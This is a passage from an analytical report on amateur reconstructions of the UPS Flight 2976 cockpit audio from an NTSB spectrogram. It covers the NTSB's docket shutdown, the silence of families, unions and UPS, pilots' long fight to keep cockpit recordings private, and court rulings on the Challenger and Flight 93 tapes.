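None of this requires the pilots' voices. The NTSB published the frequencies of both tones and when the ringing began, so anyone could generate an artificial sound with the same pitch for a mechanic to listen to. It would lack some of the character of the real noise, but it would contain no part of the cockpit recording and so would avoid the statute. Nobody appears to have identified the ringing from the posted clips.

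### Whether a flattering clip excuses posting it

Manley, a pilot himself, said he understood why the NTSB keeps final moments private. He did not argue that the crew's calmness justified the posts, but someone else could argue that the clips helped the pilots' reputations and that it is therefore hard to see who was wronged.

Only a small group knew what the pilots sounded like until somebody made a clip, and once a clip was on X it was too late to decide that it was unkind. The people who posted the audio may have listened first and judged it harmless, but they were making that judgment about three men they had presumably never met. The next spectrogram might contain a scream. If strangers were allowed to post whatever they considered flattering, the decision would in practice be made by whoever could produce a clip first with a coding tool.

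A relative might be proud of how a pilot sounded and still not want the recording of his death on Reddit, among jokes and advertisements. Another might want everyone to hear it. Since the pilots can't be asked, a flattering clip is best seen as a reason a family might agree to its release, not as a substitute for their agreement.

People who replied to the NTSB's post disagreed about releasing the audio, though the replies don't show how common each view was. One person demanded it because "the public deserves to hear". Another, who claimed always to favour transparency, doubted that hearing someone's last moments would improve anyone's understanding and worried about "shock content". A third would have let the victims' families hear the real recording if they agreed never to release it. This proposal recognises the value of hearing a voice without making the recording public, and it would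 give relatives access that the NTSB's handbook does not currently offer them.

### Whether closing everything was worth it

The journalist Matthew Keys made the clearest objection to the closure. In a reply to the NTSB, he called pulling a repository of public records unprecedented and said it was inappropriate "regardless of the reason". MiGFlug wrote of a "furious debate among investigators, pilots and engineers", but quoted no investigator or working pilot who took part in one. It is therefore hard to tell how many professionals agreed with Keys.

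Keys had a point about what the public lost. A docket lets people check an agency's conclusions against its evidence. This mattered more than usual for Flight 2976 because, as Ryan noted, the NTSB had not yet issued a final report or a probable cause. According to MiGFlug, documents showed that Boeing had warned operators about similar bearing failures as early as 2011. People in Louisville had about two and a half days to read the evidence before the site went down.

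"Regardless of the reason" is too strong, however, because the reason was good for a few days. By 21 May the method was public and took an amateur ten minutes. Any detailed spectrogram of a cockpit recording in the archive could potentially be turned into audio of another dead crew, and the publicity had just drawn attention to them. The NTSB's legal position had also weakened, because it would have been hard to defend leaving such images online after announcing that people could turn them into speech.

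The review also suggests that the closure was broad. If "thousands" of investigations means at least 2,000, the 42 that the agency held back were at most about 2 percent of them. The rest went offline only because staff had not yet checked them. Searching for files labelled as sound spectrum studies would have been quicker, but it could have missed a spectrogram on page 60 of another report. A short shutdown was safer, and it delayed most users of the archive by a few days.

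Keeping the UPS docket closed after the others reopened is harder to defend. The agency knew from the start which PDF had caused the trouble. It could have withdrawn that file and left the thousands of other pages up, unless staff suspected that something else in the docket was also a risk. People had already copied the image and posted the audio, so hiding the rest of the docket did very little for the three pilots, and the public lost access to those pages.

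The same reasoning applies to the 41 dockets that remained under review on 30 May. Keeping them closed could still protect someone, because nobody is known to have turned their spectrograms into audio. But once staff have found the spectrogram in a docket, they can remove it and reopen the rest. A review of a few weeks seems reasonable, but if any of those dockets were still closed in December, the NTSB would owe the public an explanation.

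Particle.news said the episode exposed a new trade-off between safety and transparency, and one person replying to the NTSB predicted that investigations would soon "just stay secret". The trade-off is real but smaller than this prediction suggests. A coarser image would have been enough to show the ringing, but it would work less well for brief sounds. With columns a tenth of a second wide, two bangs a twentieth of a second apart would merge into one, and the study might need to establish whether there were one or two. The NTSB could then publish a fine-grained image of only the second or so around the bangs, provided nobody was speaking. If somebody was, it would have to describe the finding in words and ask the public to trust it.

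## What the families, the pilot unions and UPS have said

No public statement about the clips is known from any relative of the three pilots, their union (the IPA), the much larger Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) or UPS. Searches pairing the clips with the names of those three organisations, two wider pilots' federations and Donna Diamond, the widow of relief officer Dana Diamond, found nothing first-hand. There is also no such statement in coverage of the clips by CNN, NPR, the aviation press and the Louisville station WDRB, or on the IPA's news pages. The searches did not cover the Wartenberg and Truitt families by name, or UPS's own newsroom, so they may have missed a statement from one of them.

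One second-hand report describes a union response. Many expressions of grief date from the months before the clips existed, and readers could easily mistake them for reactions to the clips.

### The one report of a union response

On 8 June 2026, AeroXplorer reported that pilot unions and cargo carrier associations had asked platforms to remove the recordings because of the harm to the crew's families. The article names no union or association and quotes no letter. None of the likely organisations appears to have published such a request.

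The article's chronology is also badly wrong. It says the clips spread "in the days following the crash", but the image they came from wasn't public until more than six months later. It also says the NTSB warned that fabricated content could put pressure on grieving families and colleagues, but no such warning appears in the NTSB's notice about the docket or in the agency's remarks to other outlets.

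The claim about the unions is unconfirmed, and the article is too unreliable to establish what any union thinks. The claim could still be true, since a union can write to X privately and a request of this kind would not be surprising.

AeroXplorer also wrote that UPS had not commented on the clips. This is easier to believe because no UPS comment appears elsewhere, though the article doesn't say whether anyone had asked the company.

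### The pilots' families

Donna Diamond spoke publicly about her husband's death more than two months before anyone made a clip. On 25 February 2026 she sued Boeing, General Electric and the maintenance company VT San Antonio Aerospace in a Louisville court (Leach, 2026, *Wife of UPS pilot who died in Louisville plane crash files lawsuit*). She did not sue UPS. Her claims include wrongful death, negligence and loss of consortium (the loss of a spouse's companionship), according to *Wife of Pilot Killed in Deadly UPS Aircraft Crash Sues Boeing*, a press release from her lawyers, Lanier Law Firm. She also asked for punitive damages and a jury trial.

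About a week later she gave WDRB an interview at home. She said she still waits for him as she did on every trip, although she knows he isn't coming back. Just before takeoff he had texted her "I love you wife". She said that if she could send him one more message, she would tell him that he really was a big shot, her nickname for him, and that she was proud of him. One of her lawyers, Sam Taylor, said the engine failure betrayed everything Diamond stood for, since he had cared so much about safety.

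WDRB described that text as the last thing she would ever hear from her husband. By late May, strangers were playing an approximation of the sound in his cockpit. She talked about her marriage and her loss in the interview, which doesn't show how she felt about the audio.

Captain Richard Wartenberg's estate was being sued over the crash when the clips spread. Two weeks earlier, on 7 May 2026, lawyers had filed fifteen new lawsuits on behalf of more than 100 people, including bereaved relatives, injured people and business owners. Flying Magazine's *New Lawsuits Target UPS, Boeing, Late Pilot's Estate Over Fatal Louisville Crash* (2026) lists the estate among the defendants, alongside UPS, Boeing, GE, VT San Antonio Aerospace and several insurers. The estate stopped being a defendant on 21 October.

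The captain's estate was facing a negligence claim when the clips appeared and for five months afterwards. His words in the cockpit and how quickly he acted could have mattered to that claim. But a rough copy of uncertain accuracy would have been poor evidence when the real recording existed and a judge could admit it under a protective order. There is no report of anyone using the clips in the lawsuits.

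First Officer Lee Truitt's family appears only indirectly, in FreightWaves' *UPS pilots mourn loss of colleagues killed in plane crash*, published in November, the week after the accident. Bob Travis, the IPA's president, said he had spoken to all three pilots' spouses and that such calls are always tough to make. There is no record of whether the union spoke to the families again in May or learned what they thought of the audio.

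### The unions

The IPA readily spoke to the press about the crash before the clips appeared. Travis, a former MD-11 instructor who had flown with two of the three pilots, gave interviews to NBC, CBS and FreightWaves soon after the crash. Brian Gaudet, the union's spokesman, had known Dana Diamond since 1997. He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) that the accident "hits really hard". An IPA spokesperson also discussed the investigation in *UPS Pilots Union Weighs in on Crash Investigation*, on the Kentucky public television network KET.

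Travis told CBS that the crew were highly trained and had done everything they could to prevent the outcome, according to the Independent Pilots Association's summary of the interview. The union had thus vouched for the pilots' professionalism, without the audio, half a year before Manley remarked that the audio made them seem more professional. People may find a recording more persuasive than a colleague's word, but the pilots' reputation did not depend on strangers posting one.

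As of August 2026, the Independent Pilots Association's news pages carried those interviews, items about contract talks with UPS and a report on a bill to change cargo pilots' working hours, but nothing about the clips. The union rarely posts, so it could easily have an opinion about the clips that it hasn't published there. On one page of its newsroom, the items jump from the summer of 2023 to November 2025.

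ALPA represents pilots at many other airlines, but not at UPS. The day after the crash, its president sent members a message titled *Holding IPA Pilots and the Louisville Community in Our Hearts* (Ambrosi, 2025). He offered condolences to the bereaved and help to the IPA, and reminded members that nobody can say why an accident happened until the investigation is complete.

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) issued a similar statement on 6 November, urging caution about speculation "in media and social media". The federation was referring to theories of the crash, and the date shows that it did not mean the clips. IFALPA also has a general policy that states should protect any recording made in a cockpit, however it is produced. Given that policy, it is reasonable to guess that IFALPA disapproves of the clips.

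### UPS

In November 2025, Nando Cesarone, the executive in charge of UPS's airline, expressed sympathy for the pilots' families and friends, the people of Louisville and UPS employees. In December, after the first wrongful-death suits, UPS and GE told Fortune (2025) that safety was a top priority, that they were assisting the federal investigation and that they did not comment on pending lawsuits.

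UPS said much more about the cause of the crash. In *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*, Betz (2026) reported on 2 July that the company had taken this position in filings the NTSB had just released. UPS's detailed arguments about maintenance were therefore public about six weeks after the clips appeared, though it had written them for investigators rather than reporters.

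The policy on lawsuits doesn't obviously explain why UPS said nothing about the audio. The pending cases were about the crash, and nobody is known to have sued over the audio. UPS's lawyers may have applied the policy to the audio anyway, but there is no evidence that they did.

### Other people speaking for the families

Homendy, Skores and MiGFlug described what was at stake for the families, but none of them quoted a relative. Homendy cited respect for "accident victims and their families". Skores said cockpit recordings are almost never released out of respect for victims and families. MiGFlug speculated about how the difference between a fabrication and the real thing might feel "to a grieving family", and also told readers what matters most to working pilots.

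The rest of the coverage also lacked comment from the families, the unions and UPS. Flying and Ryan relied on the NTSB's position. Michigan Public had the widest range of sources, including Manley and McElhone. The coverage did not report whether any of the pilots' families knew that a turbine maker had recreated the audio, though it did report how long he took.

WDRB had interviewed Donna Diamond less than three months before it reported on the clips, but its report doesn't mention her or say whether the station tried to reach her.

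Homendy's phrase "the families" also covered people on both sides of a legal dispute. Twelve of the fifteen people who died were on the ground, and by the time she wrote her post, some of the bereaved were suing the estate of one of the pilots. A relative of someone killed on the ground might want all the evidence made public, while a pilot's relative might want the cockpit audio kept private. Nobody has shown that they did disagree about this, but there is no basis for assuming that all fifteen families felt the same way.

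Bradley Cosgrove, a lawyer at Clifford Law Offices, which filed the first wrongful-death suits, attended the NTSB's hearing on 19 May with clients affected by the crash. The firm's statement that day, *NTSB Hearings Reveal Deficiencies in UPS Cargo Jet Crash Case* (2026), criticised the safety and maintenance processes of Boeing, UPS, ST Aerospace and the FAA. Manley did not post about the spectrogram until the next day, so the statement can't be a response to the audio either.

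None of this defeats Homendy's argument, because a rule that keeps a dead person's last moments private is most useful if it works before a relative has to complain. A widow who objected publicly would also tell more people that the audio existed, as the NTSB did. Homendy could reasonably assume that families would want privacy unless they said otherwise, but her post is evidence only of that assumption, not of anything a family told her. NTSB staff may have spoken to relatives around the time of the hearing, but neither she nor the agency's spokespeople are known to have reported a relative's view.

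### What the silence can show

The NTSB's disclosure rules don't adequately explain the silence, because they left UPS and the IPA largely free to criticise the clips. The IPA was already assisting investigators when Travis talked to FreightWaves in November about the bereaved and how the union would contribute. The rules did not apply to the pilots' relatives unless one of them had a role in the investigation.

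Litigation is a more plausible reason for caution, since the cases were open and lawyers often tell clients to say as little as possible during a case. In July, after a court sent one of the suits against UPS back to state court, Sam Aguiar, a lawyer for several families, told WDRB that Louisville families deserved a jury from their own community. In late November, a judge ordered Boeing and other defendants to hand over documents they had given to federal investigators, according to Focal News' *Judge Orders Boeing and Other Defendants to Release Withheld Documents* (2026).

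But a lawsuit doesn't always keep people quiet. Donna Diamond spoke to a television station about a week after filing hers, and Aguiar discussed the choice of court while his cases were pending. Showing that litigation kept a particular person from commenting on the clips would take evidence such as a lawyer's instruction or a refused interview, and no such evidence is public.

The relatives' public silence about the clips isn't evidence of how much distress the audio caused, or whether it caused any. A relative might never have heard of the clips, might have complained privately to X or the NTSB, or might have listened and been glad.

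The families' silence does not amount to permission, since no family is known to have agreed to the posts and there is no report that anyone who posted the audio asked.

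## Delta Flight 1141 and the pilots' case for keeping cockpit audio private

No pilots' union is known to have commented publicly on the UPS clips, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) has argued since 1963 that cockpit recordings should be only for accident investigators. Its main example is the tape from the 1988 crash of Delta Flight 1141, which television stations broadcast about a year later.

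### How the Delta tape got on television

Delta Flight 1141 crashed during takeoff from Dallas-Fort Worth on 31 August 1988, killing 14 of the 108 people aboard. According to the encyclopedia entry *Delta Air Lines Flight 1141*, the crew had not set the flaps and slats, the movable wing parts that add lift at low speed. The system that should have warned them also malfunctioned.

Michigan Public reported that before takeoff the crew joked about the dating habits of flight attendants to "get it on the recorder, you know, in case we crash". The Los Angeles Times' *Release of Air Crash Tapes Opposed* reported that the tape also contained jokes about politics and airliner accidents, and screams just before the crash.

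The NTSB did not release the tape. Julius explained that the agency had returned the original to Delta and that a Texas state court had ordered the airline to give the recording to a local television station. Local and national television then broadcast it.

By then the public could already have known that the crew had been distracted. The Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1988) that, two months after the crash, the NTSB released documents indicating that the pilots had broken federal rules and chatted with a flight attendant for 13 minutes just before takeoff. The broadcast let people hear the jokes and the screams, but they could have learned the main safety lesson without it.

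In early August 1989, all five NTSB members voted to express regret at the judge's order. They condemned the broadcast as "lurid entertainment" and backed calls by ALPA and the FAA for a law against such releases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

ALPA's lawyer James Johnson said pilots "were outraged that their privacy had been blatantly violated", according to *Cockpit Image Recorders Not Needed Or Wanted* (2004) in the union's magazine, Air Line Pilot. The union was also defending the flight's captain and copilot, whom Delta had fired. D Magazine reported that ALPA still insisted they had set the flaps and should get their jobs back.

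### What Congress added in 1990

The ban on the NTSB releasing cockpit audio predates the Delta crash. The agency first adopted it as a regulation in 1968. In 1976, Congress weakened the regulation's legal basis by narrowing an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request government records. Congress restored the protection by statute in 1982.

In 1982, many pilots also objected when the NTSB published the written transcript from an Air Florida crash in Washington a few weeks before its hearing. An ALPA spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor, for its *Inside Report (3)*, that people go over "every comma and hesitation" and try to read meaning into them. *Public Law 97-309* (1982), passed later that year, still required the NTSB to publish the relevant parts of a transcript within 60 days of an accident.

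Congress dropped that deadline in the *Independent Safety Board Act Amendments of 1990* (1990), so that readers would get the transcript along with the other evidence. Under the old rule, the UPS transcript would have been due by 3 January 2026, more than four months before it appeared.

The larger change in 1990 affected the use of recordings in lawsuits. Johnson testified at the NTSB's *Public Hearing Concerning Aviation Image Recording* (2004) that until then, airlines had given recordings almost automatically to people suing over a crash. ALPA wanted Congress to keep recordings out of lawsuits altogether. Johnson said this was "too big of a bite", partly because of worries about the constitutional right to a fair trial.

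Under the compromise, a judge must first listen to the recording in private. The judge may let a party have it only if the available transcript isn't enough for a fair trial and the recording is necessary for one. Even then, the judge must restrict its use to the case, and the court must seal any recording it admits as evidence. When Bush (1990) signed the act, he endorsed protecting recordings from "sensationalism" but also wanted litigants to receive "prompt and complete disclosure".

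Johnson had helped design these hurdles, modelling them on the protection of classified information, and expected judges to refuse most requests. He told the hearing he had been wrong, because in his experience litigants had obtained all or nearly all of the recording in every major accident case. But he knew of no recording from a U.S. crash that had reached the news media since 1990. The law had apparently prevented another broadcast like the Delta one, but it had not achieved ALPA's larger aim.

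Arthur Alan Wolk, an aviation lawyer, thought the effort to keep cockpit audio private had nothing to do with safety. In *NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy Relating to Cockpit Voice Recorder* (2000), he wrote that Congress restricted the tapes because the pilots' union lobbied for it after embarrassing recordings were released. He argued that exposing pilots' idle talk and mistakes would make flying safer.

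Wolk was right about the lobbying, since Johnson testified that he drafted some of the 1982 act's language. But Congress passed the ban six years before the Delta crash, so embarrassment over the tape can't explain it. Wolk also gave no example of a broadcast that had made pilots behave better, and the published transcripts already contain much of what he wanted people to know.

### The bargain that pilots say they made

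ALPA's case for secrecy is about more than embarrassment. Put together from the union's statements and those of its allies, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Pilots accepted recording at work on the understanding that only safety investigators would use it.
2. Publishing a recording for any other purpose breaks that bargain.
3. Pilots who expect publication will speak less freely, or will resist being recorded.
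4. Investigators will then have less evidence, and flying will become less safe.

There is good evidence that pilots wanted such a bargain, but less evidence that they got one. In 1963 ALPA asked the government to forbid the use of recordings for anything except accident investigation. In its 1964 rule, the FAA said the only purpose of requiring recorders "is to assist in determining the cause of accidents or occurrences", a phrase Julius quoted. The FAA promised not to use recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. But it said it could not bind the courts, and it did not stop employers from using recordings to discipline pilots.

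Pilots could reasonably have taken the FAA's statement of purpose as a promise. Johnson said they "felt betrayed" when recordings appeared in lawsuits. He said it was probably reasonable in 1964 for pilots to believe the recorder would be used only for safety, but he did not say anyone had guaranteed it.

Whether publication breaks the bargain is a moral question. Vernon Ellingstad, an NTSB official, raised the best challenge to the pilots' answer at the 2004 hearing when he asked why pilots should expect more privacy than people who work on camera in banks and convenience stores. Johnson replied that those cameras are there to catch criminals, but he conceded that he knew of no similar protection for the staff.

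Johnson would have done better to answer that a bank clerk who accepts a camera as protection against robbers would also have a fair complaint if the bank broadcast her death for entertainment. Her lack of legal protection may be a reason to protect her too, rather than to stop protecting pilots. This argument applies to the UPS clips even if the pilots had no general right to privacy at work, because nobody posted the clips to find the cause of the crash.

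### Whether pilots would speak less freely

The claim about pilots' speech has the weakest support. Johnson, drawing on his time as an Air Force lawyer, said that promising confidentiality had produced more spontaneous, less guarded information, including from witnesses. That is one lawyer's opinion about what people tell investigators after a crash, and it doesn't show how pilots talk to each other in the cockpit.

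Canada's safety board made a similar argument after an Air France plane ran into a ravine while landing in 2005. It said pilots would hold back from investigators in future if a court disclosed the cockpit recording. The Ontario appeal court rejected this in *Société Air France v. NAV Canada* (2010). Justice Stephen Goudge found the argument "baldly asserted" and said there was no evidence, for example, that earlier disclosures had made pilots less cooperative, according to *Canadian Court Requires CVR Disclosure*, a news report copied to a pilots' forum. The plane's first officer did not oppose the release.

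In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022), Canada's Supreme Court also allowed disclosure over the board's objection, by seven votes to two. But according to the Commercial Litigation Blog, the order gave the recording only to the litigants and their experts, consultants, insurers and lawyers. A pilot might accept that and still dread having the recording posted on X. The Canadian cases therefore weaken the claim that any disclosure silences pilots, but they don't show how publication would affect them.

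ALPA made a related claim in 2010, when a bill in Congress would have let airlines make limited use of cockpit recordings. ALPA predicted a substantial "chilling effect" from managers judging conversations out of context, according to Safety+Health's *Pilots association opposes monitoring of flight recorders*. The quoted statement includes no data. Monitoring by managers is also a different threat from public release, because a manager can discipline a pilot for a remark on a routine flight, while the public normally learns what a crew said only after an accident.

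The Delta crew are an awkward example for this argument because they joked even though they knew about the recorder and had imagined someone playing the tape after a crash. One crew proves little, but this one shows that people can forget or disregard a microphone they work beside every day.

Fear of being broadcast would do harm if it kept a first officer from questioning a captain because he worried about sounding foolish on the news. Silencing the Delta crew's jokes, however, would have been an improvement, since a rule already forbids pilots from chatting about unrelated matters below 10,000 feet. No study appears to have tested whether broadcasting cockpit audio makes pilots less willing to raise concerns. A researcher could compare transcripts from before and after the Delta broadcast, but airlines were also training crews to speak up more in those years, which could hide any effect.

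### Whether pilots would resist recording

The evidence that pilots resist recording is much better. At the 2004 hearing ALPA opposed cockpit video cameras, and Johnson said members' answer was "a resounding no" because of their experience with voice recorders. ALPA had not polled its members, so this was his impression from local councils and conversations. In 2000 the NTSB had asked Congress to protect cockpit video as it protected sound, arguing that pilots and airlines would otherwise be slower to accept cameras.

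Congress gave cockpit video that protection, but ALPA still opposed recording it, and not only because of privacy. Captain John Cox, the union's safety chairman, argued that flight data recorders already gave investigators better information. He had asked ALPA's safety department to list US airline accidents from the previous 20 years that remained unsolved, and it found none.

This opposition may have deprived investigators of evidence. A camera in the UPS cockpit, for example, might have shown whether a warning light came on when the unidentified ringing began. But the union has some control over whether such evidence is lost. If ALPA says that a leak will make pilots oppose new recorders, it is describing its own likely policy as well as a danger to safety. The government can also overrule the union, as it did on longer voice recordings.

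### From two hours to 25

A two-hour cockpit recorder overwrites its oldest audio, so if a plane keeps flying after a near miss, the recording of it is soon lost. In 2023 an American Airlines Boeing 777 taxied onto an active runway at New York's JFK airport, nearly causing a disaster, and then continued its flight. Investigators could not recover the cockpit conversation, according to One Mile at Time's *FAA Extends Cockpit Voice Recorder Rule To 25 Hours, Despite Pilot Pushback*. The blog reports that regulators counted more than a dozen incidents since 2003 in which investigators lost useful audio because of the two-hour limit.

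In 2023, the FAA proposed requiring cockpit voice recorders that hold 25 hours of audio. Congress then required them on new and existing aircraft, as the NTSB had recommended, according to AviationPros' *Homendy Applauds Passage of NTSB and FAA Reauthorization Bills*. The final rule covers newly built aircraft from 2027 and gives airlines until 2030 to refit existing passenger planes.

ALPA objected that the law requires the NTSB to protect recordings but "does not prevent airlines or others from disclosing that information". It asked for more safeguards. Ben Schlappig, who runs One Mile at a Time, found the objection strange and asked why an airline would want to publish a recording.

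The Delta case partly answers him, since a court can order an airline to do it. Recordings can also leak. After NBC aired the tape from the American Airlines crash in Colombia, ALPA's representative at the 2004 hearing asked Julius whether anyone had broken a US law or rule. "Not that I'm aware of," Julius replied. So ALPA described the gap accurately, and longer recorders make it more important because 25 hours of audio is likely to include several crews, most of whom had nothing to do with the accident.

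But the NTSB also has a strong reply, because recorders have erased evidence in actual incidents, while the claim that longer recordings would make pilots guarded is still a prediction. One union wanted investigators to use recordings only "where direct crew accounts are not available", according to View from the Wing's *Exposed*. That would make investigators rely on the memory and goodwill of people whose careers may be at risk. The better solution is to keep the 25-hour recordings and restrict what airlines and others may publish.

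### How the UPS clips change the argument

ALPA was right to fear that cockpit audio could get out, but the UPS leak began with the NTSB, the one body the law clearly bound, and not where ALPA had expected. In 2004 Johnson had suggested that the agency keep the recorder after an investigation and give the airline a blank tape. He also raised the possibility of encrypting recordings so that only the NTSB could unlock them. Either measure might have kept the Delta tape off television, but neither would have prevented the UPS clips, because the NTSB itself made the spectrogram and put it online.

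ALPA's phrase "or others" better describes the people who posted the clips. A new law could ban anyone from publishing cockpit audio, but it would have to cover reconstructions as well as copies, and it might be challenged on free-speech grounds. Checking spectrograms before publishing them would be simpler and stop the problem earlier.

The clips are a poor argument against 25-hour recorders, because how much speech could be recreated from a spectrogram depends mainly on how much sound the NTSB includes in the image, not on how much the recorder holds.

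The publicity also affected the two crews very differently. The Delta tape embarrassed pilots who had survived and were fighting for their jobs, but they could at least give their own account of what happened. The UPS pilots were dead, and Manley thought the audio made them seem more professional. The pilots' bargain gives a reason to object in both cases, because it limits what a recording can be used for, however well the crew comes across. Wolk's belief that secrecy only hides bad behaviour would give little reason to object to the UPS clips.

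The argument for making the cockpit recording public was stronger in the Delta case because the crew's distraction was relevant to why the plane crashed, unlike the UPS crew's composure.

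## Genuine last recordings: Challenger, United Flight 93 and a Florida Learjet

ALPA's case for keeping cockpit audio private begins with what pilots believed the government had promised them. Relatives of the dead can argue more simply that it hurts to hear someone they loved in the last moments of life, even if the words are already public. US courts accepted that argument for the families of the Challenger astronauts and for relatives of people killed on United Flight 93. But when a Learjet crashed in Florida in November 2026, news outlets had the co-pilot's last radio calls within hours and could legally use the audio.

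### The Challenger tape

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. About six weeks later, NASA recovered from the ocean floor a tape of the crew talking to one another and to ground control. A New York Times reporter asked for a transcript and a copy of the tape. NASA sent the transcript two weeks later but refused to provide a copy of the tape, and the newspaper sued under the Freedom of Information Act.

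The Act lets an agency withhold "personnel and medical files and similar files" if releasing them would be a clearly unwarranted invasion of personal privacy. A judge must first decide whether a record is that kind of file and, if it is, weigh the harm to privacy against the public's interest. Because NASA had conceded that the tape held nothing about the astronauts' personal lives, the trial court ruled in 1987 that it wasn't a "similar file" and ordered its release. A panel of appeal judges agreed.

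The full D.C. Circuit reversed this by six votes to five in *New York Times Company v. National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1990). The Times had said it needed the tape because the transcript lacked the astronauts' "voice inflections", which could help the public check NASA's conclusion that the crew had no warning. Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reasoned that any information in the inflections was about particular people, and that the Act protects such information even when the words are impersonal. As a comparison, he pointed out that someone who has only read the words of a Verdi opera hasn't heard it performed.

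Judge Harry Edwards, dissenting, accepted that a voice can carry personal information but thought NASA's concession meant that this recording did not. He also argued that the Act protects the people a file is about, and that this file was about the operation of a shuttle, while the astronauts were only its authors. If the Act also protected authors, he wrote, every government letter would qualify, because its style reveals something about the writer's education.

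The majority replied that such a trivial interest would lose at the weighing stage, which is a good answer. The judges also pointed out that NASA had retrieved the tape to learn what the crew knew, so it is hard to say the file wasn't about the crew.

One of Ginsburg's examples fits the UPS spectrogram well. He wrote that a picture can contain more information than the report it accompanies, so an agency might have to release the text but not the picture. The decision depends on the information in the file, whatever the agency calls it. By that reasoning, the NTSB could refuse a request for an unpublished spectrogram because it contains the pilots' inflections, even if the agency had filed it as an engineering study. The agency wouldn't have to decide whether an image counts as "part of" a cockpit recording under its own statute.

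But the exemption only permits an agency to withhold something. It would not have stopped the NTSB from putting the UPS image online unasked.

The majority also said that the government could not claim a privacy interest in a voice nobody can identify, so in principle an approximation could be too inaccurate for the privacy argument to apply. The argument probably does apply to the UPS clips, because everyone knows which three men were in the cockpit and their relatives would know how each of them talked.

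### What the families stood to lose

The appeals court left it to the trial judge, Norma Holloway Johnson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, to weigh the competing interests. She ruled for NASA in *New York Times Co. v. NASA* (1991), and the Department of Justice reported that her decision ended the lawsuit.

In the first round, the astronauts' families had tried to explain their objections to the court privately, but the court rejected their statements without weighing them. The public opinions therefore largely give NASA's version of the families' argument. NASA predicted that the press would obtain the tape, ask the families how it felt to hear the voices, and publish articles "presuming to uncover and describe the emotional state of the astronauts".

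The Times answered that the relatives had no privacy at stake because none of them spoke or was mentioned on the tape. Johnson called this specious, since courts had already recognised that families have a privacy interest in the autopsy reports of dead pilots. The newspaper also argued that nothing private could remain once NASA had published the transcript. Johnson replied that the "intimate detail" the families were trying to protect was the sound of the astronauts' voices.

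Johnson then compared the families with retired federal employees whose names and addresses an organisation had sought. The appeals court had found that the retirees had a real privacy interest in avoiding a flood of unwanted mail at home. Johnson reasoned that the families had more to fear, because they might hear part of the tape whenever a station played it.

Her reasoning about the families applies almost unchanged to the UPS clips. A widow who comes across her husband's voice while scrolling through X has the same experience whether NASA, a television station or a hobbyist put it there. It also doesn't help much that the sound is an approximation, unless it is too poor for her to recognise him.

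Johnson's reasoning about the newspaper's interest in disclosure was weaker. The Supreme Court had held in 1989 that the Act exists to tell citizens "what their government is up to", and she could not see how the crew's last thoughts would reveal anything about NASA. But the Times wanted to check whether something NASA had told the public was true, and the answer would reveal something about the agency. NASA employees who had listened swore that the only background sound was the rocket boosters. Their statements may well have been accurate, but they worked for the agency whose account the newspaper wanted to check.

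AJR's *The Press & the Law* criticised Johnson for stretching the privacy exception, both to spare the families distress and to control the reporting that might follow. The criticism about reporting is fair, since judges shouldn't withhold a record because they expect journalists to misuse it. But the families' distress was the harm that the Act required her to weigh, so the other criticism is less convincing.

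The public has a stronger case for hearing the UPS recording than for hearing the Challenger tape in one respect, because the UPS recording contains a strange background noise that investigators couldn't explain and the Challenger tape apparently had none. The case is weaker in another respect, because the NTSB neither operated nor maintained the MD-11 and had less to hide than NASA, which had run the flight it was reporting on.

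The Act's balancing test decides only what an agency must hand over, so it doesn't bind private people. Someone on Reddit doesn't have to prove that his post informs citizens about their government, and a pilot's family can't use the Act to have the post removed. If somebody had leaked the Challenger tape in 1992, Johnson's ruling would not have made it illegal for a newspaper to play it.

### Survivor privacy at the Supreme Court

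The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, which supports journalists in disputes over access to records, wrote that the government has routinely invoked the privacy of survivors since the Challenger case. The Supreme Court endorsed the idea of survivor privacy in 2004, in *National Archives v. Favish*.

Allan Favish had asked for photographs of the place where Vincent Foster, a deputy White House counsel, was found dead. Several official investigations had concluded that Foster killed himself, but Favish doubted them. Press organisations, including the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, backed his request. According to the committee, they argued that the public had an obvious interest in the unnatural death of an official who knew about an investigation of senior figures.

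The Court ruled unanimously for the government, as the Department of Justice reported in *Supreme Court Rules for "Survivor Privacy" in Favish* (2004). The Court required someone in Favish's position to provide evidence of official wrongdoing, not just suspicion. Justice Anthony Kennedy also made clear that the privacy at stake belonged to Foster's family, not Foster himself.

Because the right belongs to the families, the argument about the UPS clips doesn't require anyone to work out whether the dead can be wronged, or what the three pilots would have wanted. Only the families of the three men heard in the clip have a claim. They could also agree to a release, which would be odd if the right were the pilots' own.

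*Favish* was about photographs, so the Supreme Court has not said the same about a voice. The case also fell under the Act's exemption for law-enforcement records, which is easier for the government to use than the one NASA relied on. But the Challenger families won under the stricter test, which suggests that voice recordings would be protected at least as well as photographs.

### Who heard the Flight 93 tape

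Hijackers seized United Airlines Flight 93 on 11 September 2001, and it crashed in Pennsylvania after passengers tried to retake it. Investigators recovered an audible cockpit recording from only this one of the four planes hijacked that day. The victims' families heard it privately on 18 April 2002, according to AP's *Judge: Jury will hear Flight 93 recording*, and some told reporters about "yelling and screaming" and muffled voices.

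In 2006, prosecutors wanted to play the Flight 93 cockpit recording to the jury deciding whether to execute Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda conspirator. The Los Angeles Times' *Sept. 11 Cockpit Recording to Play at Moussaoui Trial* reported that they also asked the judge, Leonie Brinkema, to keep the tape and its transcript from the public afterwards. Brinkema instead suggested releasing the recording after the jury had heard it, but indicated that she would withhold it if any victim's relative objected in writing, according to JURIST's *Moussaoui jurors to hear Flight 93 tapes* (2006).

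At least three people objected to distributing the audio of the Flight 93 tape to the public. In her order in *United States of America v. Zacarias Moussaoui*, Judge Brinkema noted that none of them opposed playing the tape in open court or publishing the transcript. She ruled that the victims' privacy and the relatives' concerns outweighed any public right to the recording. JURIST's *Moussaoui judge rules against public disclosure of Flight 93 tapes* (2006) reported that only the jury and others in the courtroom would hear it.

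The public got the transcript. CBS News counted 17 jurors and alternates and 150 spectators in the courtroom. It reported that some families objected to the tapes "being played publicly", which is easy to misread as an objection to playing them in court. The objectors in Brinkema's order had accepted that.

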